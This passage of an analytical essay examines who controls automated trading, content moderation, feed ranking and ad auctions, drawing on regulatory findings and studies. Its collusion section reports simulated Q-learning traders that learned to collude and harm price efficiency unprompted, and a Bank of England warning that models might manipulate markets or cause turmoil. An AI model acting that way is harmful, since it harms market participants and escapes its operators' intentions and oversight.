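Borch's later book, *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), is based on more than a decade of fieldwork and over 200 interviews. According to the University of Copenhagen's announcement of the book, also titled *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), he describes "trading automatons", semi-independent systems that generate their own strategies and are opaque even to their designers. The announcement presents machines as possibly becoming the main agents in markets. That would be a large change from a few years earlier, when Hansen and Borch found that only a small number of firms relied entirely on complex machine learning.

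Hansen and Borch also suggest that power inside firms is moving to machines. They build on an idea from the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon, that someone who condenses a mass of evidence into a conclusion gains power over colleagues who see only the conclusion, because they have to take it on trust. If a neural network now does the condensing, Hansen and Borch argue, the power increasingly lies with the network. This is a loose use of "power", since a forecasting model does not favour any outcome. It is more accurate to say that the staff have lost the ability to check a conclusion they depend on, and that nobody has gained it.

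### Choosing a model that people can follow

Many firms refuse to trade on a model they can't explain. A researcher at a large British hedge fund told Hansen and Borch about a model that had performed well in backtests covering ten years. Senior managers rejected it because nobody could say where its predictions came from. "It was the best we had ever done", the researcher said. Hansen and Borch add that the investment companies Man Group and BlackRock shelved models for the same reason. The trade publication Risk.net reported that JPMorgan stopped using a neural network to execute trades because the network was too hard to interpret.

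Many of the researchers agree with their managers. *The virtue of simplicity* (Hansen 2020) describes quants who prefer simple models partly because they are easier to understand and control. These quants like Ockham's razor, the principle that one should not multiply things without necessity. They want a "feel" for a model, meaning that they grasp its basic logic and can interpret its output, but they do not expect to account for every detail. That would probably be enough for a researcher to guess how the model would behave in a crisis.

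Teams do not always test new models thoroughly. At a conference in London in 2018, Hansen heard a data scientist from a Dutch clearing bank say that his team had run only a few tests on a new model "because it works. And I have deadlines too!"

Opacity in trading is therefore partly a choice. A firm can decide how much profit to give up in exchange for understanding its models, and the managers who rejected the fund's best model gave up a good deal. But if opaque models do earn more, cautious firms may lose clients to less cautious competitors. Each firm would then have a choice that the industry as a whole did not. Some opaque models only look better because they are overfitted, and a firm that rejects one of these gives up less profit than it seems to. The interviews do not show whether opaque models more often earn more or only appear to.

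Better tools for explaining models could make the choice easier. Risk.net's *The AI explainability barrier is lowering* describes two of them. *Shapley values* divide a prediction among the signals that went into it. For example, a model might forecast a gain of 5 using price momentum and news together, 2 using momentum alone, 1 using news alone, and 0 using neither. Adding momentum first raises the forecast by 2, and adding it after news raises it by 4, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. The same method gives news a value of 2, and the two values add up to the full forecast of 5. A real model may have thousands of signals, so firms usually calculate only some of the combinations.

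The other tool is a *surrogate*, a simple model that people train to imitate a complicated one. Daniele Bianchi, a finance professor at Queen Mary University of London, told a conference that such tools had made the choice between simple models and effective ones a "false dilemma". That seems too strong, because a researcher can use a Shapley value to see which signals drove a forecast, but not whether the pattern behind it will last. A surrogate that imitates a model closely in normal times may also fail to match it in a crash, when the firm most needs to know what the model will do. Bianchi calls the tools imperfect. Their clearest benefit so far is helping firms approve complex models for trading more quickly, which could lead to more such models in the market.

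### One firm's mistake

A firm can lose control of trading software that uses no machine learning. On 1 August 2012, ordinary code caused the American broker Knight Capital to lose more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, as the SEC described in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had written new code for the program that sent its customers' orders to exchanges, and a technician copied it to seven servers but forgot the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When the market opened, the orders that reached the eighth server turned Power Peg on again. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted them, so the server kept sending orders. While handling 212 customer orders,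 Knight's system made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight's staff then made things worse by removing the new code, which they guessed was at fault, from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then activated Power Peg too. Before the market opened, the system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not set these up as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

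People had written every rule that Knight's system followed, and engineers could explain the failure afterwards, but not in time to limit the losses. Using a kill switch in the first minute would have saved most of the money, even if nobody knew what was wrong. Designers who can stop a system promptly may therefore be in a better position than those who understand it but need 45 minutes to stop it.

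### A crash that no firm chose

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several percent in a few minutes and then mostly recovered. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission explained the fall that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. An investment company wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. It used an execution algorithm that aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume. The people who set it up gave it no limit on price or time.

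Under this rule, selling could lead to more selling. If other traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in a minute, the algorithm would aim to sell 900 in the next; if they exchanged 30,000, it would aim to sell 2,700, even if they were only passing the same contracts back and forth. According to the regulators, fast-trading firms began doing roughly that. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The high volume made buyers seem plentiful, but few firms were willing to hold what they bought.

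The fall ended after the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. During the pause, selling pressure eased somewhat and buyers returned. Meanwhile, some individual shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

Hansen and Borch note that this account is still contested. The exchange's owner disputed how much the big seller mattered, and prosecutors later blamed part of the crash on Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large orders he meant to cancel. On any of these accounts, people made choices that contributed to the crash. The seller, for example, could have set a price limit. But none of the firms chose the crash, and each could have tested its own program thoroughly without discovering what the programs would do together. Knight could have prevented its disaster by copying a file to one more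 server, but no single firm in May 2010 had an equivalent fix that it could be sure would work.

### How trading programs can learn to collude

Interaction between trading algorithms can also benefit the firms that use them and harm everyone else. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji showed how this can happen in a simulated market based on a standard model by the economist Albert Kyle.

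In each round, a few speculators learn what an asset is worth and choose how much of it to trade. Other traders place random orders. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the orders but not who placed them. Suppose the asset is worth 10 and would trade at 8 without the speculators' orders. The speculators want to buy, but the more they buy, the closer the price moves to 10 and the less they earn on each unit. Together, they would earn the most if they all bought a little. But each could earn more by buying more while the others held back, so in a competitive market they buy more and push the price towards 10.

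Dou and colleagues did not give their speculators a strategy. Each one was a program that used *Q-learning*, a method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps an estimate of how much each possible order will earn in each situation. After every round, it updates the estimate for the order it used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round).

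The number α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The program usually chooses the order with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, less often as time goes on. The programs learned to place smaller orders than competing traders would, and earned more as a result, although they never communicated and nobody programmed them to cooperate.

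The programs reached this outcome in two ways. When there were few random orders, they could detect from the price that one of them had traded too much. They learned to respond by trading heavily for a while, which wiped out the profits, and then returning to small orders. A program that traded too much lost more from this response than it had gained, so keeping its orders small was more profitable. Human cartels punish cheating members in a similar way.

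When there were many random orders, the programs could learn little about one another from the price, so this kind of punishment could not work. They still ended up trading cautiously, because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose, ignoring future profits, that a large order earns 10 on average and a small one earns 9, and that α, the weight given to each new result, is 0.1. If bad luck makes one large order lose 10, its estimate falls to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. The program switches to small orders and may hardly ever try a large one again, so the estimate stays too low. If good luck makes a large order earn 30, its estimate rises to 12, but the program keeps using large orders and ordinary results bring the estimate back towards 10. Only bad luck therefore has a lasting effect, and this effect is strongest for large orders because luck affects their profits more. All the speculators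 learned in the same way, so they all became too cautious.

Dou and colleagues call these two routes artificial intelligence and artificial stupidity. In both, prices carry less information about what the asset is worth, which harms anyone who relies on those prices.

The simulations show that such collusion is possible, not that it happens in real markets. The programs were simple, all used the same method, and practised for a very large number of rounds in a market whose basic rules never changed. Real firms use different models and keep replacing them, and new competitors can enter when profits are high. Real markets could become more like the simulations if many firms bought similar models from the same few suppliers. The designers also set much of the simulation themselves, including α and how often the programs experimented. A designer who knew about the bias could reduce it by making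 the programs experiment more, but her employer would then earn less.

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, raised the same possibility. It warned that models might come to collude or manipulate markets "without the human manager's intention or awareness". It also suggested that a model could learn that market turmoil creates chances for profit, and then act to cause turmoil. The committee described these as risks and did not claim to have found a case. Risk.net says the committee may be more imaginative than most of the industry, but adds that quants had also raised the possibility of collusion.

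### What trading rules can and cannot reach

Regulators mostly respond to these dangers by telling each firm to keep its own software under control. In the United States, the SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted six months after the 2010 crash, covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. Before sending orders, these brokers must run automatic checks that block any order that exceeds preset credit or capital limits, or that looks like a mistake because of its price or size or because it is a duplicate. The broker must control these checks itself, review them regularly and have its chief executive certify each year that they comply with the rule. The rule was in force when Knight failed, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it.

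The European Union has more detailed rules on how firms build and run their programs. Under MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, and a detailed regulation from 2017, a firm must test an algorithm before using it, and someone designated by senior management must approve its release. The firm must monitor trading as it happens, with alerts within five seconds of a problem, and must have a kill switch that can cancel all of its waiting orders at once. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. A firm could meet that requirement without being able to explain why a neural network made a particular forecast.

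Such checks would catch an error like Knight's if a firm applied them properly. They are less useful when every order looks normal. The trades that resulted from Wu's alleged changes could have passed any check on price and size, because the fault lay in the forecasts behind them. The same is true of the kind of collusion Dou and colleagues simulated, in which the programs trade too little. Laws against cartels also offer limited help, because American law generally requires an agreement between competitors and the programs never make one.

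Rules for exchanges can limit some of the harm that rules for individual firms miss. EU exchanges must be able to halt trading when prices move sharply. US exchanges now pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. These pauses can interrupt a crash before anyone has explained it, but they don't correct prices that are slightly wrong all the time.

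### The five tests in trading

The answers to the five tests depend a great deal on whether the question is about one firm's software or about the market.

| Test | Inside one firm | Across the market |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Researchers and managers choose what the models predict, how much risk to take and the limits | Nobody, though regulators and exchanges set some limits |
| Who can foresee the behaviour? | Researchers, in broad terms, if conditions resemble the past | Nobody reliably, since firms keep their programs secret |
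| Who can explain it? | Researchers, fully for simple models and partly for neural networks | Regulators try, but others may dispute the explanation for years |
| Who can correct it? | Researchers and managers, once they notice a problem | Regulators, slowly, by changing rules or penalising firms |
| Who can stop it? | Staff with a kill switch, if they use it in time | Exchanges, by pausing trading |

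The designer-control view fits the middle column well, because even firms that cannot explain a neural network can cap its positions, reduce its share of the money or refuse to use it. But designers can have different interests, and Two Sigma's managers apparently did not know what one of their researchers was doing. The lost-control view is more convincing in the right-hand column, and would be even if every firm used simple models, because the trouble in 2010 came from how programs responded to one another.

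Correction is the least secure of the five inside a firm, because somebody has to notice the problem and want to fix it. Knight's staff noticed within minutes because the firm was losing money so quickly. Wu's alleged changes lasted 21 months, during which some clients gained. If a firm's programs and its rivals' programs learned to hold back together, the firm's managers would see steady profits and positions well within their limits, so they would have little reason to look for a problem and even less to correct it.

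## Who decides what a social media feed shows or removes?

Social media companies automate decisions about whether a post stays up and how high it appears in each user's feed. In both cases, a number chosen by a few employees can affect millions of posts. A faulty trading program usually loses money, so somebody at the firm notices, but social media companies have no such simple signal. A feed that makes people angry may also keep them scrolling, and a user whose post disappears may never complain.

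### How software removes a post

An automated removal system can learn to apply a written policy from labelled posts, then remove any post whose score for breaking the policy is above a threshold. The labels can come from moderators' rulings, so moderators may help train the system that replaces them. Users whose posts are removed can usually appeal to a person or to another automated system.

Suppose users publish 10 million posts in a day and 100,000 of them break the rules (these numbers are invented). The company is choosing between a strict threshold, where the software removes only posts with high scores, and a looser one.

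| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 60,000 (60%) | 80,000 (80%) |
| Rule-breaking posts missed | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Permitted posts removed by mistake | 9,900 (0.1%) | 49,500 (0.5%) |
| Mistakes as a share of all removals | 14% | 38% |

The looser threshold removes 59,600 more posts without anyone choosing them individually, and about two-thirds of these removals are mistakes. The share of mistakes is this high, even with an error rate of 0.5 percent, because permitted posts outnumber forbidden ones by 99 to 1.

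Engineers can estimate in advance roughly how many posts a change to a classifier's threshold will affect, though not which ones. They ask people to label a random sample of posts, run the classifier on the sample, and count the mistakes at each threshold. The estimate is only good while new posts resemble the sample, and a war can change what people post overnight. The measured error rate also depends on whose labels the company treats as correct when, for example, two labellers disagree about whether a joke is a threat.

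The threshold also affects how much work is left for people. If one in ten users whose posts are wrongly removed appeals, reviewers receive 990 justified appeals a day under the strict threshold and 4,950 under the looser one. A company that chooses the looser threshold without hiring more reviewers will have to keep users waiting or let software answer the appeals.

### How much moderation people still do

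TikTok said in August 2025 that automated systems made more than 85 percent of its removals for rule-breaking. At the time, it was proposing to cut hundreds of moderation and safety jobs in Britain, with some of the work going to other European offices and outside contractors. Meta reported that year that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had begun to outperform human reviewers in some policy areas. It used them to take posts out of reviewers' queues when the models indicated with high confidence that the posts broke no rule. In 2026 it said it would rely less on outside contractors as newer systems took over more of the work.

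The share of removals that software makes is an imperfect measure of who decides. Spam and copies of known files are easy to remove in bulk, so software can make most removals while people handle most of the difficult ones. On the other hand, the figure leaves out every post that stayed up because a classifier gave it a low score and no person looked at it.

Language models also change who can adjust the rules. An ordinary classifier learns a policy from labelled examples, so a new policy may require thousands of new labels. A language model can work from the text of the policy, so a policy writer can change its behaviour by editing a paragraph. This lets a small group set policy more quickly. The writer still has to test the new paragraph on real posts, because the model may not apply it as intended.

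Meta's executives changed the company's content rules and its thresholds for automated removal in January 2025. In *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025), Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on topics such as immigration and gender. Meta would also focus automated detection on severe violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, and set a higher confidence threshold for removing anything. Kaplan estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes.

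Meta later reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half by the first quarter of 2025, while bullying and violent content had become slightly more common on Facebook. One would expect both changes from a stricter threshold for removing posts. Executives chose a goal, and the system moved in the direction they wanted, with roughly the increase in harmful content they had accepted. However, the figures are Meta's own, and looser rules also reduce mistakes by permitting posts that the company used to forbid. The Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and without saying whether it had first assessed their effects on human rights.

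### How X ranks posts

Ranking affects more posts than removal does, because most posts are permitted and most users see only a few of them. X has published more about its ranking than its large competitors have. Its For You feed draws on recent posts from accounts the user follows and on posts from strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. The software first discards some, such as duplicates and posts by people the user has blocked, then scores the rest.

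In older ranking systems, engineers designed many of the inputs, known as hand-engineered features. For example, an engineer might have the system count how often a user had liked a particular author in the past month. X now uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which takes in the user's recent activity and learns which patterns matter. Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* reports that this activity covers the last 128 posts the user engaged with. For each candidate post, the transformer predicts the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, report it and so on. X says that a post's score does not depend on which other posts are in the batch, because the transformer assesses each post separately.

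X then combines the predictions in a weighted sum, as in the earlier example of posts A and B, but with many more actions. In August 2026, it published the weights it was using. Antipov (2026) reports them in detail in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending it in a private message | 5 |
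| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

These weights multiply the probability of each action, not the count, as X explained in a note it added the day after publishing the code. A user is on average more than a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it, so a report needs a large weight to matter. Social Media Today misread the weights as points for each action, which would mean that one report cancels 468 likes.

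Suppose a user has a 5 percent chance of liking a post and a 0.005 percent chance of reporting it. The chance of a like adds 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 to the score, and the chance of a report subtracts 234 × 0.00005 = 0.0117. If a report had a weight of −1, it would subtract only 0.00005 and would hardly ever change the order of posts. Coordinated groups also have less influence than the table suggests. According to Antipov, the ranking system counts a negative reaction only if the post appeared in that person's home feed, so people who open a post from a link in order to report it should not have the same effect.

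X's claim to have removed hand-engineered features applies to the predictions, but its staff still use rules to adjust the scores afterwards. One rule multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the account. Another gives each further post by the same author a lower multiplier, down to a minimum of 0.25, so that one person doesn't fill the feed. A third raises some posts by little-known authors to about fifteenth or sixteenth place.

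Labels can override the score. Some spam labels leave a post visible to the author's followers but keep it out of strangers' recommendations. One label, reserved for emergencies, puts a post behind a warning and removes it from the home feed. The code shows what this label does, but not how X's staff decide that there is an emergency.

### What X published and what it withheld

X has released the code in stages. In January 2026 it published the system's structure and the list of actions it predicts, but left out the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). PPC Land (2026) noted that the release also lacked the training data, the trained model and the advertising code, although Musk had promised the advertising code. In May, X added a small trained model that outsiders could run and the code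 for placing advertisements in the feed. In August it added the weights, the visibility filters and the code that trains the full model. For experiments, X supplied synthetic data instead of its users' records.

Outsiders can now see what X rewards, but without the real data they cannot reproduce the predictions that the weights multiply. They also have to trust that X runs the code it published. Musk promised in July 2026 to let outside reviewers check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* pointed out after an earlier release in 2023 that platforms tend to change their weights often, so even an accurate list can soon be out of date.

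John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that decisions were moving into neural networks that even X's own engineers don't understand. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at a media institute in Hamburg, agrees that the important choices now lie inside the model, but he thinks this suits X's owner, Elon Musk. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, he argues that Musk no longer needs programmers to write his political views into the code, because a model trained on engagement has learned that anger keeps people on the platform.

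Wiedemann combines the two views by arguing that nobody designs the political slant, but the person in charge can see it and leave it alone. This argument holds only if the slant exists, which nobody can establish from source code. It also makes the model sound more independent of X's staff than it is. The model can predict that a post will draw replies, but people decided that a reply counts ten times as much as a like.

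That choice may be harmful. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* describes research in which users mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of their interactions, but the posts they replied to clashed most with their own values. If the system treats an angry reply as a sign of interest, it will show the user more similar posts. X's staff could lower the weight given to replies without understanding anything else about the model.

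### The owner's own posts

The most direct reported use of such a setting came in February 2023, when X was still called Twitter. Musk's post about the Super Bowl had about 9.1 million views, while President Biden's had nearly 29 million. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which relied on unnamed sources and internal documents, reported that Musk flew back to California that night to demand an explanation. His deputies had told engineers that they would lose their jobs if they didn't fix the problem, and about 80 people worked on it. By Monday afternoon the system was boosting Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000 and exempting him from the rules that stop one account from flooding the feed. Twitter soon reduced the boost but did not remove it.

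Musk called the report bogus and blamed a disgruntled employee. He said the engineers had repaired two faults. One was an overloaded service that had failed to deliver up to 95 percent of his posts to followers. The other was a formula that penalised large accounts for the total number of people who blocked them, when it should have used the percentage. His explanation is partly compatible with the report. Platformer also reported that some engineers thought his posts were appearing only about half as often as they should, so they may have found real faults and also added a boost.

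Data from outside the company are inconclusive. Many users found a dozen or more of Musk's posts in their feeds that Monday, which is consistent with a boost but does not show how large it was. The code that Twitter published the following month included a routine for measuring how often the system showed posts by particular groups of users, one of which consisted of Musk alone. The routine did not increase his reach. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that Twitter deleted it after people noticed. The published code could also double a paying subscriber's score among strangers and quadruple it among followers, so Twitter was clearly willing to favour some accounts by hand.

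In *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X during the 2024 US election*, Graham and Andrejevic (2024) found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138 percent after 13 July 2024, well above the trend for other prominent accounts. Musk endorsed Donald Trump that day, after a gunman shot at Trump, so public interest may explain much of the rise.

If Platformer's account is right, it is strong evidence for designer control, specifically by an executive over engineers. Shortly before, Musk had fired a senior engineer who told him that his view counts were falling partly because people were less interested in him. The engineers understood the ranking system better than Musk did, but this gave them little authority once he had decided what result he wanted. Even so, he could not set the size of his audience. In the days after the change, one of his posts reportedly got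 118.4 million views and the next got 49.9 million.

### Facebook's weights

Facebook's executives have also changed what its feed rewards, with less predictable results. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* that the internal scoring gave a like one point, an emoji reaction or a simple reshare five, and a substantial comment 30.

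Publishers and political parties found that arguments produced a lot of comments. Facebook's researchers reported that one party in Poland thought its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 percent negative. The company's data scientists warned that misinformation, toxic content and violence were unusually common among reshared posts.

An engineer can apply new weights to the predictions for yesterday's posts and see at once how their order would have changed, but cannot calculate what a Polish political party will write next month once it learns which kinds of posts rank higher. Facebook's difficulty came largely from people adapting to the ranking, which would also have happened with a fully readable formula.

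Facebook learned about these effects, and its staff proposed that it stop favouring posts that seemed likely to travel through long chains of reshares. The company did this for posts about politics and health, but according to an internal memo from 2020, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend it to other subjects if that would substantially reduce interactions. Facebook had not foreseen the effects, but it chose to keep part of their cause in place. It rejected the larger accusation that the original change had divided society, and said that partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed.

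Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that in 2017 Facebook gave every emoji reaction five times the weight of a like when ranking posts. Its data scientists later confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to four in 2018 and to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on the site did not measurably fall. The change was technically easy, but Facebook took three years to reach zero.

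Executives could act much faster in an emergency. Days after the American election in November 2020, employees showed Zuckerberg that false claims about the vote were spreading widely. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that he agreed to give more weight to an internal score for the quality of news publishers. The change made large news organisations more prominent and highly partisan pages less so. Some employees wanted to keep it, but the company treated it as temporary.

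The same article describes an experiment in which Facebook engineers trained a model to find posts that users would consider "bad for the world" and moved those posts down the feed. This worked, but people opened Facebook less often, so the engineers' managers chose a weaker version that did not reduce visits.

### A slant that Twitter could not explain

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1 percent of users on the old feed, which showed the newest posts first. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2022) used this group in *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* to measure how much ranking increased the reach of elected politicians' posts in 2020. An amplification of 100 percent means that ranking doubled the posts' reach.

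In Britain, the figure was 176 percent for Conservative politicians and 112 percent for Labour. In Canada, it was 167 percent for Conservatives and 43 percent for Liberals. Ranking helped the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied, all except Germany. The researchers did not find that ranking helped extreme parties more than moderate ones.

Several of the researchers worked at Twitter, but they could not say what caused the pattern. Right-wing politicians might have written posts that attracted more replies, or their supporters might have used the site differently. Twitter said finding the cause was much harder than measuring the effect, because the effect came from interactions between people and the platform. This is good evidence for part of the lost-control view, because the company had run the ranking for four years with full access to the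 code and data, and still could not explain one of its main political effects.

Twitter could have corrected the effect without explaining it, for instance by raising the scores of posts from parties that the ranking disadvantaged. But somebody would first have had to decide how much reach each party deserved, and few companies would want to announce such a decision. Twitter could also easily lose its ability to measure the effect. In November 2022, after buying the company, Musk dismissed most of the team that studied the harms of its algorithms.

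### What happens when researchers change the feed

A slanted feed might not change people's minds. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested this with Meta's cooperation. For three months around the 2020 election, they moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, including more from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

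The experiment compared Facebook's ranked feed with a chronological one while the company's emergency measures were in place. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these measures reduced misinformation in the ranked feed. Readers might therefore credit Facebook's usual ranking with protection that came from a temporary change. The randomised comparison was still sound for the feed Facebook was running at the time, but whether the result applies to its normal feed is disputed. A company that controls a feed can therefore also influence the evidence about it.

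Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the study in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without X's help. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. Their main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the ranking on and of switching it off.

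The table shows the difference between users who switched and similar users who stayed where they were, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
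| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and none in the right-hand column is. When Gauthier and colleagues combined the questions about policy and current events into one index, turning on the ranking moved users 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. That is enough to move a user from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The ranking did not measurably change which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

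The mix of posts may explain this. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained about 20 percent more conservative posts and 3 percent more liberal ones. It also had 27 percent more posts from political activists and 58 percent fewer from news organisations. Users who switched to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, so by the end even their chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Users who turned the ranking off kept following the same accounts, which may be why their views stayed the same and why Guess and colleagues found no effect.

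Other explanations are possible. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may differ from other users in ways the survey did not measure, and may react differently to the same posts. This group had only about 1,200 people, so the estimates for switching the ranking on are fairly imprecise. Most participants self-reported whether they had kept to their assigned feed. X has since replaced the ranking system, so the effect may now differ in size or direction.

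The experiment shows that X's ranking influenced people, but not that anyone at X intended it to. Huszár and colleagues had found a tilt to the right under Twitter's previous owners, and a system that rewards engagement could produce one even if nobody designed it to. The data don't show whether the tilt arose this way, whether Musk wanted it, or whether he knew about it and was content to leave it.

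Switching off a feed's ranking does not undo its effects on users, which is a reason to doubt that an off switch guarantees control. A trading firm that uses a kill switch may be left with positions it does not want, but it can usually sell them. When a company turns off its ranking, users still follow the accounts they started following while it was on, and they keep the opinions they formed.

### What European law requires

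The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders some influence over the systems that select and remove posts. Platforms must describe in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems, which select and order posts. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, and must assess and reduce any risks their systems create to matters such as elections and fundamental rights. When a user complains about a removal, qualified staff must supervise the decision, and the platform cannot rely on software alone.

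These duties cover a system's goal and effects without requiring anyone to explain each prediction. The European Commission has been slower to enforce them on ranking than on simpler matters. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* notes that the Commission fined X 120 million euros in December 2025 for transparency failures. The fine concerned verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not ranking. In January 2026 the Commission extended a separate investigation to cover X's move to a ranking system based on Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI.

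### Removal and ranking under the five tests

Designers are in a stronger position over removal than over ranking, mainly because a written rule gives people something to check the software against.

| Test | Removing posts | Ranking posts |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Executives and policy staff, through rules and thresholds | Executives and engineers, through weights and multipliers |
| Who can foresee the behaviour? | Engineers, in total, while new posts resemble old ones | Engineers, for existing posts, but nobody reliably once people adapt |
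| Who can explain it? | Reviewers can compare a post with the rule, but the score gives no reason | Engineers can list the predictions and weights, but not why the model made those predictions |
| Who can correct it? | Reviewers for one post, and engineers for later ones | Executives, if they accept the cost in engagement |
| Who can stop it? | The company, if it is willing to leave more harmful posts up | The company, or a user who switches feeds, though earlier effects may last |

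The designer-control view is right about the first and last rows, and the lost-control view has good evidence in the second and third. In the cases where insiders' accounts or documents have become public, problems more often went uncorrected because executives didn't want to accept the trade-offs than because engineers couldn't fix them. For example, Facebook could have set the weight of the angry reaction to zero in 2018. Twitter's political slant is the main exception, since nobody there knew what had caused it.

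Users have a small part in deciding what a feed shows. Every like, reply and block can become training data, so millions of people together shape what the model predicts. But no user can choose how much a reply should count in the formula, and a reply to an infuriating post still counts as a reply even if the user wrote it to say that she never wants to see another.

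## Who decides which advertisement a person sees?

Media buyers used to choose where an advertisement ran, such as in a particular magazine or during a television programme. On Facebook or Google, software picks an advertisement for each person by running an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. The auction's designers work for the platform, not the advertiser. The advertiser wants to pay less for customers, and the platform would like to charge more. At a trading firm, by contrast, the quants and managers both want the firm to make money.

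### How an advertiser wins

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta uses to rank competing advertisements:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for an action, such as a click. The estimated action rate is a learned model's prediction of how likely this person is to take that action. The quality score is another estimate, which covers things like the image and text. The advertisement with the highest total value wins.

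In an invented example that leaves out the quality score, advertiser A bids $10 for a click and the model estimates a 2 percent chance that the person will click, so A's value is $0.20. Advertiser B bids $6, but the model estimates a 4 percent chance, so B's value is $0.24 and B wins despite the lower bid.

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. B needed a value of $0.20 to match A, so B pays $0.20 ÷ 0.04 = $5 for a click instead of the $6 it bid. If the model had given B a 3 percent chance of a click, B's value would have been $0.18, and A would have won and paid $0.18 ÷ 0.02 = $9 for a click.

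It is hard to say who decided that B would win. The advertisers chose their bids, but the higher bidder lost. The model's estimate of 4 percent made the difference, and nobody at the platform chose that number, though somebody chose to multiply bids by estimates. A would have won if the platform had ranked advertisements by bid alone, or if the formula had added $0.05 for the quality of A's advertisement. As with the weights in a feed, the people who write the formula decide what kind of advertisement tends to win without knowing which one will win a particular auction.

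### What advertisers have handed over

Many advertisers no longer choose their bids. On Meta's platforms, an advertiser usually sets a budget and Meta's software bids for each user on the advertiser's behalf, so the software supplies all three numbers in the formula. Imana and colleagues note that Meta does not tell advertisers what it bid or what each user cost.

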